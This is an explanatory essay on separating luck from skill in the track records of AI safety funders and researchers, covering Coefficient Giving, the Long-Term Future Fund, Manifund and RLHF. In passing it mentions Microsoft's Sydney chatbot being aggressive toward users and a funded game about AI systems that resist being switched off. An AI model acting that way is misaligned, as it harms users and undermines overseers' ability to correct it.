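# Separating luck from skill in the track records of AI safety researchers and funders

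## What counts as a track record in AI safety, and who relies on it

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropy pays for much of the work done outside companies and governments, and grantmakers have to decide whom to fund. The results they care about most, such as a lower risk of catastrophe, take years to appear and may never be visible. So they look at what a researcher or organisation has done before, often focusing on a few conspicuous successes. How reasonable this is depends on how much of that success came from skill rather than luck. Skill here means the part of past performance that would carry over to new bets of the same kind, and luck means the rest.

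Suppose two funders each have three famous successes in AI safety, but the first has made 12 grants and the second has made 300. A donor who hears only about the successes cannot tell that one in four of the first funder's grants succeeded, compared with one in a hundred of the second's. The three successes show only that each funder can make a grant that turns out well, which is true of almost anyone who makes enough grants. Even the grant counts do not settle which funder is better, because the second may have backed much riskier projects and the first may have joined projects that others had already found and funded.

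Strictly, a track record is all the bets a person or organisation has made and their outcomes, including the ones nobody talks about, but everyday usage is looser. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that he had struggled for years to put the organisation's track record into words, until his team drew up a short summary of its biggest wins. The summary has five entries, which Coefficient Giving (2025) also presented to prospective donors when it announced its new name. The entry on AI credits the organisation with jumpstarting the field from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

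All five wins may be real, but anyone listing wins picks them by how they turned out, and this list leaves out the total number of grants. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 in 2025 alone. Berger has been open about some disappointments. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he regretted moving too slowly on lead poisoning and conceded that the world responded badly to COVID-19 despite the organisation's earlier grants for pandemic preparedness. Many funders are less candid, but this is still far from a full list of bets and results.

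### One grant, and the terms needed to judge it

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project by students affiliated with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The project became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), now one of the field's main training programmes. According to Coefficient Giving, it runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars, admits 4 to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

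The grant was a bet, a choice made under uncertainty whose result comes later. A researcher who spends two years on one method for reading the inner workings of a neural network is also betting, as is a forecaster who publishes a date by which AI systems will reach some ability.

The MATS grant was also a hit, a rare success that accounts for a large share of a portfolio's total value. Funders in this field deliberately look for hits. Berger describes such grants as having a low probability of working and an enormous benefit if they do. *Grantmaking*, the page where the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy sets out its principles, goes further, saying that matching even one of the great philanthropic successes of the twentieth century would justify all of Longview's efforts. A funder who works this way can fail most of the time and still have good judgement. But the value of the whole portfolio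 then depends on a handful of events, which are a poor sample for inferring anything about the person who chose them.

To judge how impressive the MATS grant is, a donor would need a base rate, which is how often bets of a given kind succeed across everyone who makes them. The relevant kind here might be small first grants to student projects. If one in a hundred of those grows into a major institution, a funder that made 300 should expect three successes, and the second funder in the example above is average. If the rate is one in a thousand, the same funder should expect 0.3 successes and has done remarkably well.

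The 80% figure for MATS alumni is a proxy outcome, something measurable now that stands in for the result that matters. Funders hope that alumni will use their jobs to make AI less dangerous, which is much harder to observe than whether they have those jobs. The amount a funder spends is a weaker proxy, because a funder can double its spending by lowering its standards. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that grantmaking treats rising dollar totals as a proxy for the number of good opportunities her team is finding, but rightly cautions that moving money is not the goal.

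Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or grant. A programme that admits about one applicant in twenty selects people who had a fair chance of entering the field anyway, so its counterfactual impact on careers is smaller than the 80% suggests, though we can't tell how much smaller from the percentage alone. The same question applies to funders. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Berger whether safety organisations such as Redwood Research, a technical research lab, would exist without philanthropic money. Berger answered that they clearly would not. He is probably right, but his answer concerns philanthropy as a whole, and Coefficient Giving's share of the credit depends on what other donors would have done in its place. Berger made a similar correction when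 he listed a malaria vaccine among the organisation's wins, giving much more of the credit in a footnote to a colleague who had co-invented it as a graduate student than to the organisation's later funding.

### Luck in the result and luck in the opportunity

Luck can affect how a bet turns out. The Stanford students might have graduated and dropped their project, or a key organiser might have taken a job elsewhere, and the $250,000 would have funded only one summer for five people.

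Luck can also determine who gets the chance to make a bet. Berger observes that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had large sums to give, from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and very few competitors in AI safety. A funder with equal judgement who arrives in 2026 does not have that opportunity. Similarly, a student who happened to join a small group in its first year had a choice of untouched problems that was no longer available to an equally able student who came five years later.

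Early entry into AI safety may not have been all luck. Open Philanthropy chose AI deliberately, by asking how important, neglected and tractable each cause was, at a time when the choice looked strange to other philanthropists. Berger told Smith that the early bets now "look quite prescient", but in the same interview he recalled that the original reasoning rested on a low probability of a very large outcome. A funder who reasons this way about many causes should expect most of them to come to nothing, so one success is weak evidence of skill. The decision to enter AI safety was also a single bet, however many grants followed, because most of the AI wins would have disappeared together if AI had stalled in 2018.

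The choice made in 2015 seems to be some evidence of skill at picking causes, but much weaker evidence of skill at picking among hundreds of AI safety proposals in 2026, because that is a different kind of bet.

### Three questions that people merge

When people cite a famous success, they tend to conflate whether the outcome was good, whether the decision was good, and whether the person who made it will decide well again.

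The MATS grant had a good outcome, at least on the proxies. Whether the decision was good depends on what the funder could have known in 2019. Suppose the project had a 5% chance of producing $20 million worth of benefit and a 95% chance of producing nothing. Its expected value would then have been 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million, four times its cost. The grant would have been an excellent decision even though the project had a 95% chance of failing. Conversely, a funder who backs a friend's project without reading the plan has decided badly, even if the project thrives.

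Berger writes that many of Coefficient Giving's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". This fits two explanations of why staff funded them. Staff may have seen promise in what others saw as a student club, or they may have been unable to tell the future MATS from a dozen similar projects and funded it because the grant was small. The outcome is the same either way, but what staff wrote down beforehand would help distinguish the two. Some funders keep such records. Longview Philanthropy, for example, includes numerical predictions and the best case against each grant in its reports to donors, then later checks how the grant performed against expectations and whether its staff would make it again.

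A track record predicts future decisions only to the extent that the decision-makers and the kind of decision stay the same. At Coefficient Giving, both have changed. At the start of 2025, most of the leadership team had been in their roles for less than six months. Three of the longest-serving staff on AI strategy left during that year, and the organisation planned to hire about 70 people in 2026. Its grants have changed even more. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Several people who worked on these problems for years before they became popular still lead teams there, but a record of small speculative grants from the 2010s is an uncertain guide to grants hundreds of times larger. Even when the same people make the same kind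 of grant, unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).

### Who judges whom

The research organisation FAR.AI says on its page *Grantmaking* that it has little capacity to evaluate applicants, so it considers only researchers "nominated by experts with a strong track record". The phrase could refer to the experts' record or the researchers', but either way FAR.AI is using past success as a substitute for evaluation it lacks the capacity to do. The money for the programme came from a $12 million grant by Open Philanthropy. A donor who trusts Open Philanthropy's record is therefore also relying on the judgement of FAR.AI and the experts it consults.

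The sums are larger for research organisations. Coefficient Giving, which gives past performance real weight, cites Redwood Research's record of pioneering research agendas in explaining a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution has no record of its own, so anyone judging it on past success must rely on Irving's. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is a more extreme case. He holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. It did so 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman's skill at mathematics is beyond dispute, and the field's best mathematicians may well listen to him, but building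 an institute takes different skills from proving theorems.

Funders judge training programmes mostly by where the alumni end up, and donors judge the grantmakers. According to Coefficient Giving, one of the most common reasons wealthy people give for not donating more is that they doubt their own ability to find outstanding opportunities, so it is natural for them to look at an adviser's past successes. Grantmakers occasionally judge one another. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, partly to test ways of moving money toward the funders who use it best. Coefficient Giving points out that failing companies run out of money and that philanthropy has no equivalent. A foundation with poor judgement can keep making grants as long as its donor is content, so the donor's assessment of its track record is one of the few checks on it.

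Grantmakers consider more than reputation. Longview's staff also ask how competent the key people are, what would happen without the grant, and why it might fail. But grantmakers are short of the time needed to answer these questions.

### The sums at stake in late 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists eleven funders whose expected giving for the year adds up to roughly $1.8 billion, though the figures are often guesses and count some money twice. If taken at face value, they show Coefficient Giving providing more than half of the total, so the field depends heavily on how well one organisation chooses what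 to fund.

A much larger sum may follow. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in it. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report, valued those pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have yet to settle the timing, amounts or recipients, according to the company filing cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). They may also have to wait up to a year before they can sell most of their shares. A charitable fund that the company has set up with 5% of its stock, and donations by its employees, would add to that sum.

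Only part of this money is meant for AI safety. Pollard describes charities in fields from global health to animal welfare hoping for a share, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists political campaigns and malaria nets among the other likely beneficiaries. But a small part would change the field, since one per cent of the founders' pledges is $1.12 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Many of the new donors will have demanding jobs and no experience of grantmaking. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, names that organisation and Longview among the advisers best placed to receive their money.

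In March 2026, one grantmaker roughly estimated that only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The bulletin's table adds up to about 109, apparently because it counts staff in a wider range of roles. If 30 to 60 people direct $1.8 billion a year, each is responsible for $30 million to $60 million on average. Another $1.12 billion in a single year would add $19 million to $37 million to each person's share and leave them less time to examine what an applicant's reputation is based on.

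## Collecting the whole record, including the failures

A donor who wants to know what a reputation is based on needs a list of bets, and the easiest list to find is biased toward successes. Successful projects keep their websites, hire people and come up in conversation, while failed projects mostly just stop. Judging a record by the successes that stayed visible is called survivorship bias, and it makes almost everyone's record look better than it is, including the records of people who aren't trying to hide anything.

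### How failures disappear

Suppose a funder made 100 grants and 20 succeeded. The invented figures below show what a donor would see as more of the 80 failures are left out of the record.

| What disappears | Successes still visible | Failures still visible | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 30 failed projects end quietly | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 20 more failed grantees leave the field | 20 | 30 | 40% |
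| 14 grants go unreported, 12 of them failures | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| The funder names only its five best grants | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The funder's judgement is the same in every row.

People rarely announce that a project has failed. In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, set up in 2017 to make grants for AI safety and other work on the long-term future, approved $100,000 for a video game. The game was meant to explain why it is hard to build an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later a critic searched for it and found no mention outside the fund's own website. Without that search, hardly anyone would have counted the project as a failure. The fund manager who evaluated the application agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, and said that most early-stage projects of this kind end the same way.

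People who leave the field are hard to trace. They stop posting about AI safety, and an evaluator may be unable to ask them what they did with their grants. Surveys of training programmes' alumni have the same weakness. At the funder, the person who knew what a grant was for may also have left before anyone asks.

Other grants never become public. In the fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. Private grants can include successes as well as failures, so leaving them out doesn't always make the funder's record look better, but it does make the success rate less certain. If each of those grantees had one grant and 60% of the other 275 grants succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 50%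 to 66%.

Even the number of grants is missing for some funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports 226 grants for Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 234 for Manifund, a much smaller funder. It has no count for Longview Philanthropy, which gave about $60 million that year, or for Macroscopic, which gave about $30 million.

Rejections are also decisions, and they leave even less trace. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected more than 60% of applications in the period that Bergal and colleagues covered. If some of those projects succeeded with other funding, that should count against the fund's judgement, but outsiders can't check without the names of the rejected applicants. Funders do sometimes admit that they missed things. In 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it had at times wished other funders had made different bets from its own.

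### An evaluation of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund at least published most of its decisions as it made them. When it announced its April 2019 round, the fund said what each grant was for, such as a one-day biosecurity summit or a research assistant for a researcher who ran role-playing exercises on AI strategy (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). So a list of grants existed before anyone knew how they would turn out. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere used the fund's announcements to check what had become of the grants from that round and the November 2018 round (*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*).

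He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He searched for each grantee on Google and on two websites where much of the field discusses its work, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and mostly did not contact the grantees or consult other people. The grantees had had at least two years by then to produce something. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed, and sorted the grants into five classes.

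| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that Miles had other income and that what mattered was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change. The other grant was $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser reported that the money kept it running until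 2020, after which it supported itself. Sempere thought the case for the centre's impact had hardly changed in three years and rated the grant as successful as expected. Both ratings rely on proxies for impact, and the second also relies on the grantee's own account.

The six grants with very little information matter most for the success rate. They took 36% of the money, averaging about $48,000 each against $30,000 for the rest. If all six failed, 11 of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, or 48%. If all six succeeded, 17 did, or 74%. Dropping the six and reporting 11 of 17, or 65%, assumes that the grants nobody could trace did as well as the ones that were easy to find. Measured by money instead of by number of grants, the success rate ranges from 41% to 76%.

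Sempere put the success rate at "30 to 40%", below the 48% to 74% range. He gave no calculation. He may have counted only the grants that beat expectations, which make up 35% of the 17 he could judge, or he may have discounted some that merely met them. Under the stricter definition, the full range is 26% to 52%, so anyone who repeats his figure should say what counts as a success. He found the rate disappointing but acknowledged that it might reflect the right amount of risk for a funder looking for hits.

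He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. Excluding them was proper, but the grantees an evaluator knows personally are not a random sample. They may be better connected and more successful, or he may have heard privately about failures that a search would miss. Adding the five as unknowns widens the range to 11 to 22 successes out of 28, or 39% to 79%.

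Sempere found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they were applying to do seemed to perform significantly better, which would be a reason to follow track records. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a page on how the organisation takes risks, likewise describes the link between past and future performance as one of its most consistent findings, but gives no figures. The link is plausible, but part of the difference Sempere saw could come from how he searched. An experienced video maker has a channel and an established researcher has a list of publications, so finding out what they did with a grant takes minutes. A newcomer's work may be equally good but sit in a private document.

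Suppose there are ten experienced grantees and ten newcomers, with six successes in each group. If a search finds five of the experienced grantees' successes but only three of the newcomers', the apparent success rates are 50% and 30%, although the two groups did equally well. Sempere had evidence that something like this was happening. He first took a lack of results online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of those grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He published no breakdown by experience, so we can't tell how much of the difference would remain after a more thorough search.

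Sempere kept the grant-by-grant version private, although he showed it to some of the fund's managers. He worried that a negative public review would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and that a mistaken one would hurt them even more. This is a good reason for discretion, and it also helps explain why failures are so hard to find. He published the totals without the names, which gives donors most of what they need.

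### The fund after 2021

Sempere's evaluation is now mainly of historical interest. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund, counts more than 820 grants by the fund, worth just under $35 million, so the 23 he evaluated are less than 3% of the total. The fund also changed. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and at the end of 2022 the managers adopted a stricter standard that would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

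Nobody seems to have published a comparable evaluation of the later grants. The closest substitute is the fund managers' writing about their own decisions. In Bergal and colleagues, Linchuan Zhang reassessed a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting website. Zhang felt "really good" about the grant in March 2022 but was less sure of its value by June 2023 because, although the team was doing well, money had become much scarcer. Dated notes like these are useful because readers can see how an opinion changed. But the managers chose which grants to discuss at length, and they were evaluating their own decisions.

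Such candour can make a funder look worse than one that lists only its wins. Asya Bergal, the fund's outgoing chair, wrote about its shortcomings in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. People who read the draft took it for a negative verdict, so Bergal added a passage explaining that the fund had probably done a fair amount of good.

In 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided to close it because they wanted to spend their time on other work and because some of the grants they liked best had caused legal difficulties for the fund's host organisation. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, so its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, took a new name and will have to earn its own reputation. That is unusually scrupulous, but once a fund has closed,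 few people have a reason to find out what happened to its grants, and donors comparing funds will mostly look at those still open.

Outside checks are scarce as well. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund since 2023 after assessing it. According to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it approached eight potential evaluators and grantmakers working on catastrophic risks that year, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for assessment. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an assessment in 2027. It also plans to include private grants in its published totals without naming them, which would close one of the gaps in its predecessor's record.

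### How Coefficient Giving presents its wins

The 2019 seed grant to MATS is probably the most often told success story in AI safety grantmaking. In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Alexander Berger used it to show how early bets can grow. His other examples were Coefficient Giving's first grants to campaigners for more housing and its 2015 hiring of Lewis Bollard to run its work on farm animal welfare. The organisation said publicly when it hired Bollard that he might be too inexperienced for the job. His success is better evidence than most because the staff saw the risk and took it anyway, but Berger chose his hiring as an example in 2026, when he knew how well it had gone.

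A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in 2026 quoted the MATS story at length as evidence that AI safety grantmakers have a strong record. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave the programme $316,000 in June 2022, listed that grant first among the highlights of its own report. Both funders may deserve some credit. But a donor who adds up the successes that funders list will count MATS more than once and miss the student projects that failed.

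The same former grantmaker wrote that many of the most impressive wins were too sensitive to name, and suggested that anyone considering a career in grantmaking ask grantmakers for more evidence in person. This is believable, especially for policy work, where publicity can harm a grantee. But an outsider can't give much weight to successes that nobody will describe, and grantmakers presumably keep quiet about sensitive failures too. It seems fairest to treat the results of all such grants as unknown.

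Coefficient Giving's page *Hits-Based Giving* gives three examples of failure: research on genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives; advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of which did not lead to the hoped-for government funding; and scientific projects that stalled or finished without advancing their fields. The page does not name the grantees, and none of the examples is from AI safety. The successes each get a paragraph with names and numbers. Cari Tuna, who chairs the organisation, similarly told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that many of its bets would not succeed, then described science grants that had been extraordinary successes.

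Berger's letter mentions a slow start in the organisation's technical AI safety grantmaking. Like his regret about lead poisoning, this concerns grants the organisation did not make soon enough. Such regrets are easier to publish than failed grants because they embarrass no grantee, but donors learn less from them about how well the staff choose grants.

Coefficient Giving could give a fuller account of its AI safety grants without doing new research. It says the staff who investigate grants estimate the chance of success beforehand and track how those forecasts turn out, and that it tries to avoid funding projects when it can't say what success would look like. Without naming anyone, it could publish how many AI safety grants from a given year met their goals, how many did not and how many it can't yet judge, which would be more informative for donors than another account of how MATS began.

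### Manifund's favourites and disappointments

Manifund gives experts, called regrantors, budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to pass on to projects they like. It publishes each grant with its size, the regrantor's name and the reasons for it, partly so that regrantors build up track records. This makes its list more complete than most, but it recommends that people with confidential projects seek money from other funders, so some of the grants that are hardest to check end up in those funders' records.

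In 2025 a new member of Manifund's staff reviewed six of its AI safety grants, three that he liked and three that he liked less. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* lists the favourites as $143,200 to start the research group Timaeus, $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research. The three he liked less were $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI for a new test of AI systems, $250,000 for an online magazine about AI safety, and $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. These three grants totalled $550,000, almost three times as much as the favourites.

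Funders rarely name grants they have doubts about, but none of these three had failed. Richardson mostly objected that they made poor use of Manifund's speed and flexibility. Epoch AI already had large funders, and Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor who paid for the magazine, ran the organisation launching it. Manifund's Austin Chen added in a note that the grants were not necessarily bad. Hendrycks disputed the inclusion of the magazine, which was only a couple of weeks old, and proposed that Manifund consider an older grant of his instead. The most clearly disappointing results came from one of the favourites. The research survey got about half as many upvotes as the previous year's edition, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared.

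By 2026 Manifund was raising money for another round and had become less cautious. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its list of top hits includes Timaeus, ChinaTalk and the grant that Hendrycks had suggested, which paid for a widely used test of AI systems' knowledge of dangerous subjects. It leaves out all three disappointments from 2025. The listed grants total about $741,000, or 14% of the $5.2 million that regrantors had given away by then. Manifund links to a dashboard of every regrant, so a donor willing to put in the effort could look into the other 86%.

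Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) uses a calculation to argue for judging by hits. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 and merged in 2026 into Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 Manifund gave Timaeus would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all of Manifund's regrants put together.

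The result depends on the 20%, which is a guess. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution's grant, its success no longer covers the $5.2 million. The calculation also measures success by how much money another funder, Coefficient Giving, later provided, and that funder could be wrong about Resolution. Even if the valuation is right, it shows that the programme was worth its cost only if the other grants did no serious harm. Richardson worried that Epoch AI's test might help companies build more capable AI systems sooner. A list of successes leaves out harms of that kind, as well as the grants that achieved nothing.

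### How to build the list

An evaluator should decide which bets to include before looking at any results, using a rule that ignores how the bets turned out. Sempere did this by taking two complete rounds of grants. Someone checking Manifund could take every AI safety grant on its dashboard from 2023. If a funder publishes only highlights, the evaluator can ask for the total number and value of its grants over the same period. If the funder declines, the evaluator can treat everything outside the highlights as unknown.

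The same approach works for researchers, whose less successful projects often appear in funders' records. Bergal and colleagues list the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, starting in 2019, on topics ranging from power-seeking AI to steering language models by altering their internal workings. Someone who knew only his most popular paper would miss most of these grants.

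The next step is to copy each bet's goal and deadline from the original application or announcement. Without a deadline, a project that has "not yet" succeeded might never be counted as a failure. If the evaluator has a conflict of interest over a grant, someone else should judge it so that it stays on the list.

The next step is to search for results, which should include emailing anyone whose work is hard to find. A bet that still can't be traced counts as unknown, since Sempere's follow-ups showed that finding nothing online does not always mean a project failed. Private grants also count as unknown unless the funder is willing to report their results in aggregate.

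The evaluator can then report two success rates, one counting every unknown as a failure and the other counting every unknown as a success. Sempere's range of 48% to 74% is good enough for a donor who would be satisfied with a 40% success rate. A donor who wants 60% would have to follow up the six grants with unknown outcomes, each of which would narrow the range by about four percentage points. An email might be enough to resolve some of them, since Sempere wrote to the organiser of the Moscow centre and received a detailed reply.

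## Scoring researchers whose results take years to judge

An evaluator can find out by email whether a community centre stayed open, but rarely whether a piece of research made AI safer. Even when the evaluator has found every project a researcher worked on, most of those projects will still be at an early stage. A paper has to influence other researchers, and then the AI systems people use, before it affects the risk itself.

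### From a paper to an effect on risk

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the few ideas from AI safety research that has travelled most of this path. People compare answers from an AI model, and a second model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano traces his work on RLHF back to a post he wrote in 2015. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and soon published a first successful project. He hoped to have the method working on language models by the first half of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving started the team that finished the first language-model version in 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022.

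| Stage | What an evaluator can measure | Time from the 2015 post | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Whether the method worked in the authors' tests | 2 years | The tests may not carry over to stronger models |
| Uptake | Citations, follow-up papers, people who join the work | 2 to 4 years | Attention is not the same as usefulness |
| Deployment | Whether companies train their products this way | About 7 years | Companies adopt what sells |
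| Effect on risk | Nothing directly | Still unknown after 11 years | Every estimate depends on disputed beliefs about AI |

Published results usually concern models much weaker than the ones people worry about. Work that rules out a popular idea may be worth more than a positive result, but it is harder to publish and easier to overlook.

Citations measure attention, and researchers cite papers they disagree with as well as papers they build on. Counts also depend on where people publish. Anthropic puts much of its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, on its own website, so some databases undercount its citations. Studies of scientific careers have also found that luck greatly affects which papers become famous.

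Deployment is better evidence that a method works, but a company may adopt it for reasons that have little to do with safety. RLHF was in wide use by 2023, when there was still relatively little public work on its flaws.

Credit gets harder to divide at each stage. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over the team. Ryan Lowe led the effort to bring RLHF into OpenAI's products, and Christiano believes John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. As with MATS, a donor who gave each of them full credit would count one success several times.

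The fairest comparison is between researchers at the same stage. Someone who started a line of research in 2023 may have no work in deployed systems yet and still be doing as well as Christiano was in 2018.

### A success that may have done harm

RLHF has been very successful by most measures, but people who share Christiano's worries about AI disagree about whether it made the world safer or more dangerous.

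Christiano defends work on RLHF by arguing that researchers learn more about hard problems once they have built simple solutions and seen how they fail, and that more ambitious plans for supervising AI use many of the same components. His critics reply that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable, which sped up progress toward dangerous ones. Christiano thought this effect was small, because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" at the time and other people would have developed it anyway. In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

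Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and he attributed most of this to RLHF. The discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* showed that they had partly misunderstood each other. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. But Habryka thought the extra money would do three to five times as much to speed up dangerous AI as other AI spending, because more of it would go directly toward building human-level systems.

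They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought that ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that a convenient chat interface mattered more. Habryka took Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. Sydney was aggressive toward users, and he considered it commercially unviable. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

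Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could have made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. This is right, but an evaluator then has to use the same counterfactual for both harms and benefits. If Christiano brought RLHF forward by a year, he brought forward both what researchers learned from it and the investment boom that followed.

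Christiano returned to the question on the Dwarkesh Podcast in autumn 2023. He guessed that the acceleration caused by ChatGPT was bad on balance, but he wasn't sure, because the publicity had also led governments to start preparing. In his footnote he had called an earlier wake-up "plausibly positive". He still thought that alignment research as a whole (work on getting AI systems to do what people want) reduced the risk of an AI takeover enough to outweigh the faster progress. But he accepted that someone who worried more about other dangers could reasonably conclude the opposite, since an obedient AI is also more useful to a dictator.

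More data about ChatGPT would not settle that kind of disagreement. An evaluator can record RLHF as a clear success in its first three stages and estimate its effect on risk as a range that includes negative values. The same distinction applies when judging Resolution by Irving's record. His work on RLHF is strong evidence that he can turn a research idea into something companies use, but much weaker evidence that the result will reduce risk.

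### The people who were early

In a 2026 essay, Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist who now works at Coefficient Giving, makes a broader argument from past success. In 2015 he went to a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed by how much people there talked about AI. He wrote an article saying so, and now thinks he was obviously wrong.

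Matthews names three people he met there. Chris Olah more or less founded the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shapes Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. In Matthews's telling, all three bet their careers on AI becoming hugely important, and it worked out better than he could have imagined. He now trusts "this specific community" much more, even when its predictions sound wild. He calls this a blunt heuristic, and still doubts some of the wilder predictions.

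Like Open Philanthropy's early AI grants, the three successes all depended on AI taking off, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that, as of 2015, AI had a 10% chance of taking off, and that each of the three had a 50% chance of becoming prominent if it did and no chance otherwise. Each then had a 5% chance of success. If their successes were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But AI only had to take off once, so the chance was 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80, which is a hundred times higher.

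Adding more people helps less when their bets are correlated. If every pair among *n* bets has correlation *r*, their average result is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent bets. With a correlation of 0.5, ten bets are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two.

Matthews also chose his examples after he knew how things had turned out. In 2015 Askell was working on a philosophy PhD and Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Matthews notes that neither had yet moved to AI safety full-time, so two of his three examples hadn't made the bet when he met them. A fairer test would track what happened to everyone at the conference who had argued that AI was about to matter. Some presumably left the field or spent years on approaches that didn't work.

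Even a perfect record on AI progress would not show that these people reduced the risk from it. Companies have commercial reasons to study how their models work and stop them from misbehaving, so some of this research would probably have happened without a safety movement. Fears about AI also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have since done a great deal to speed up AI. Matthews is also partly vouching for a bet his own employer made.

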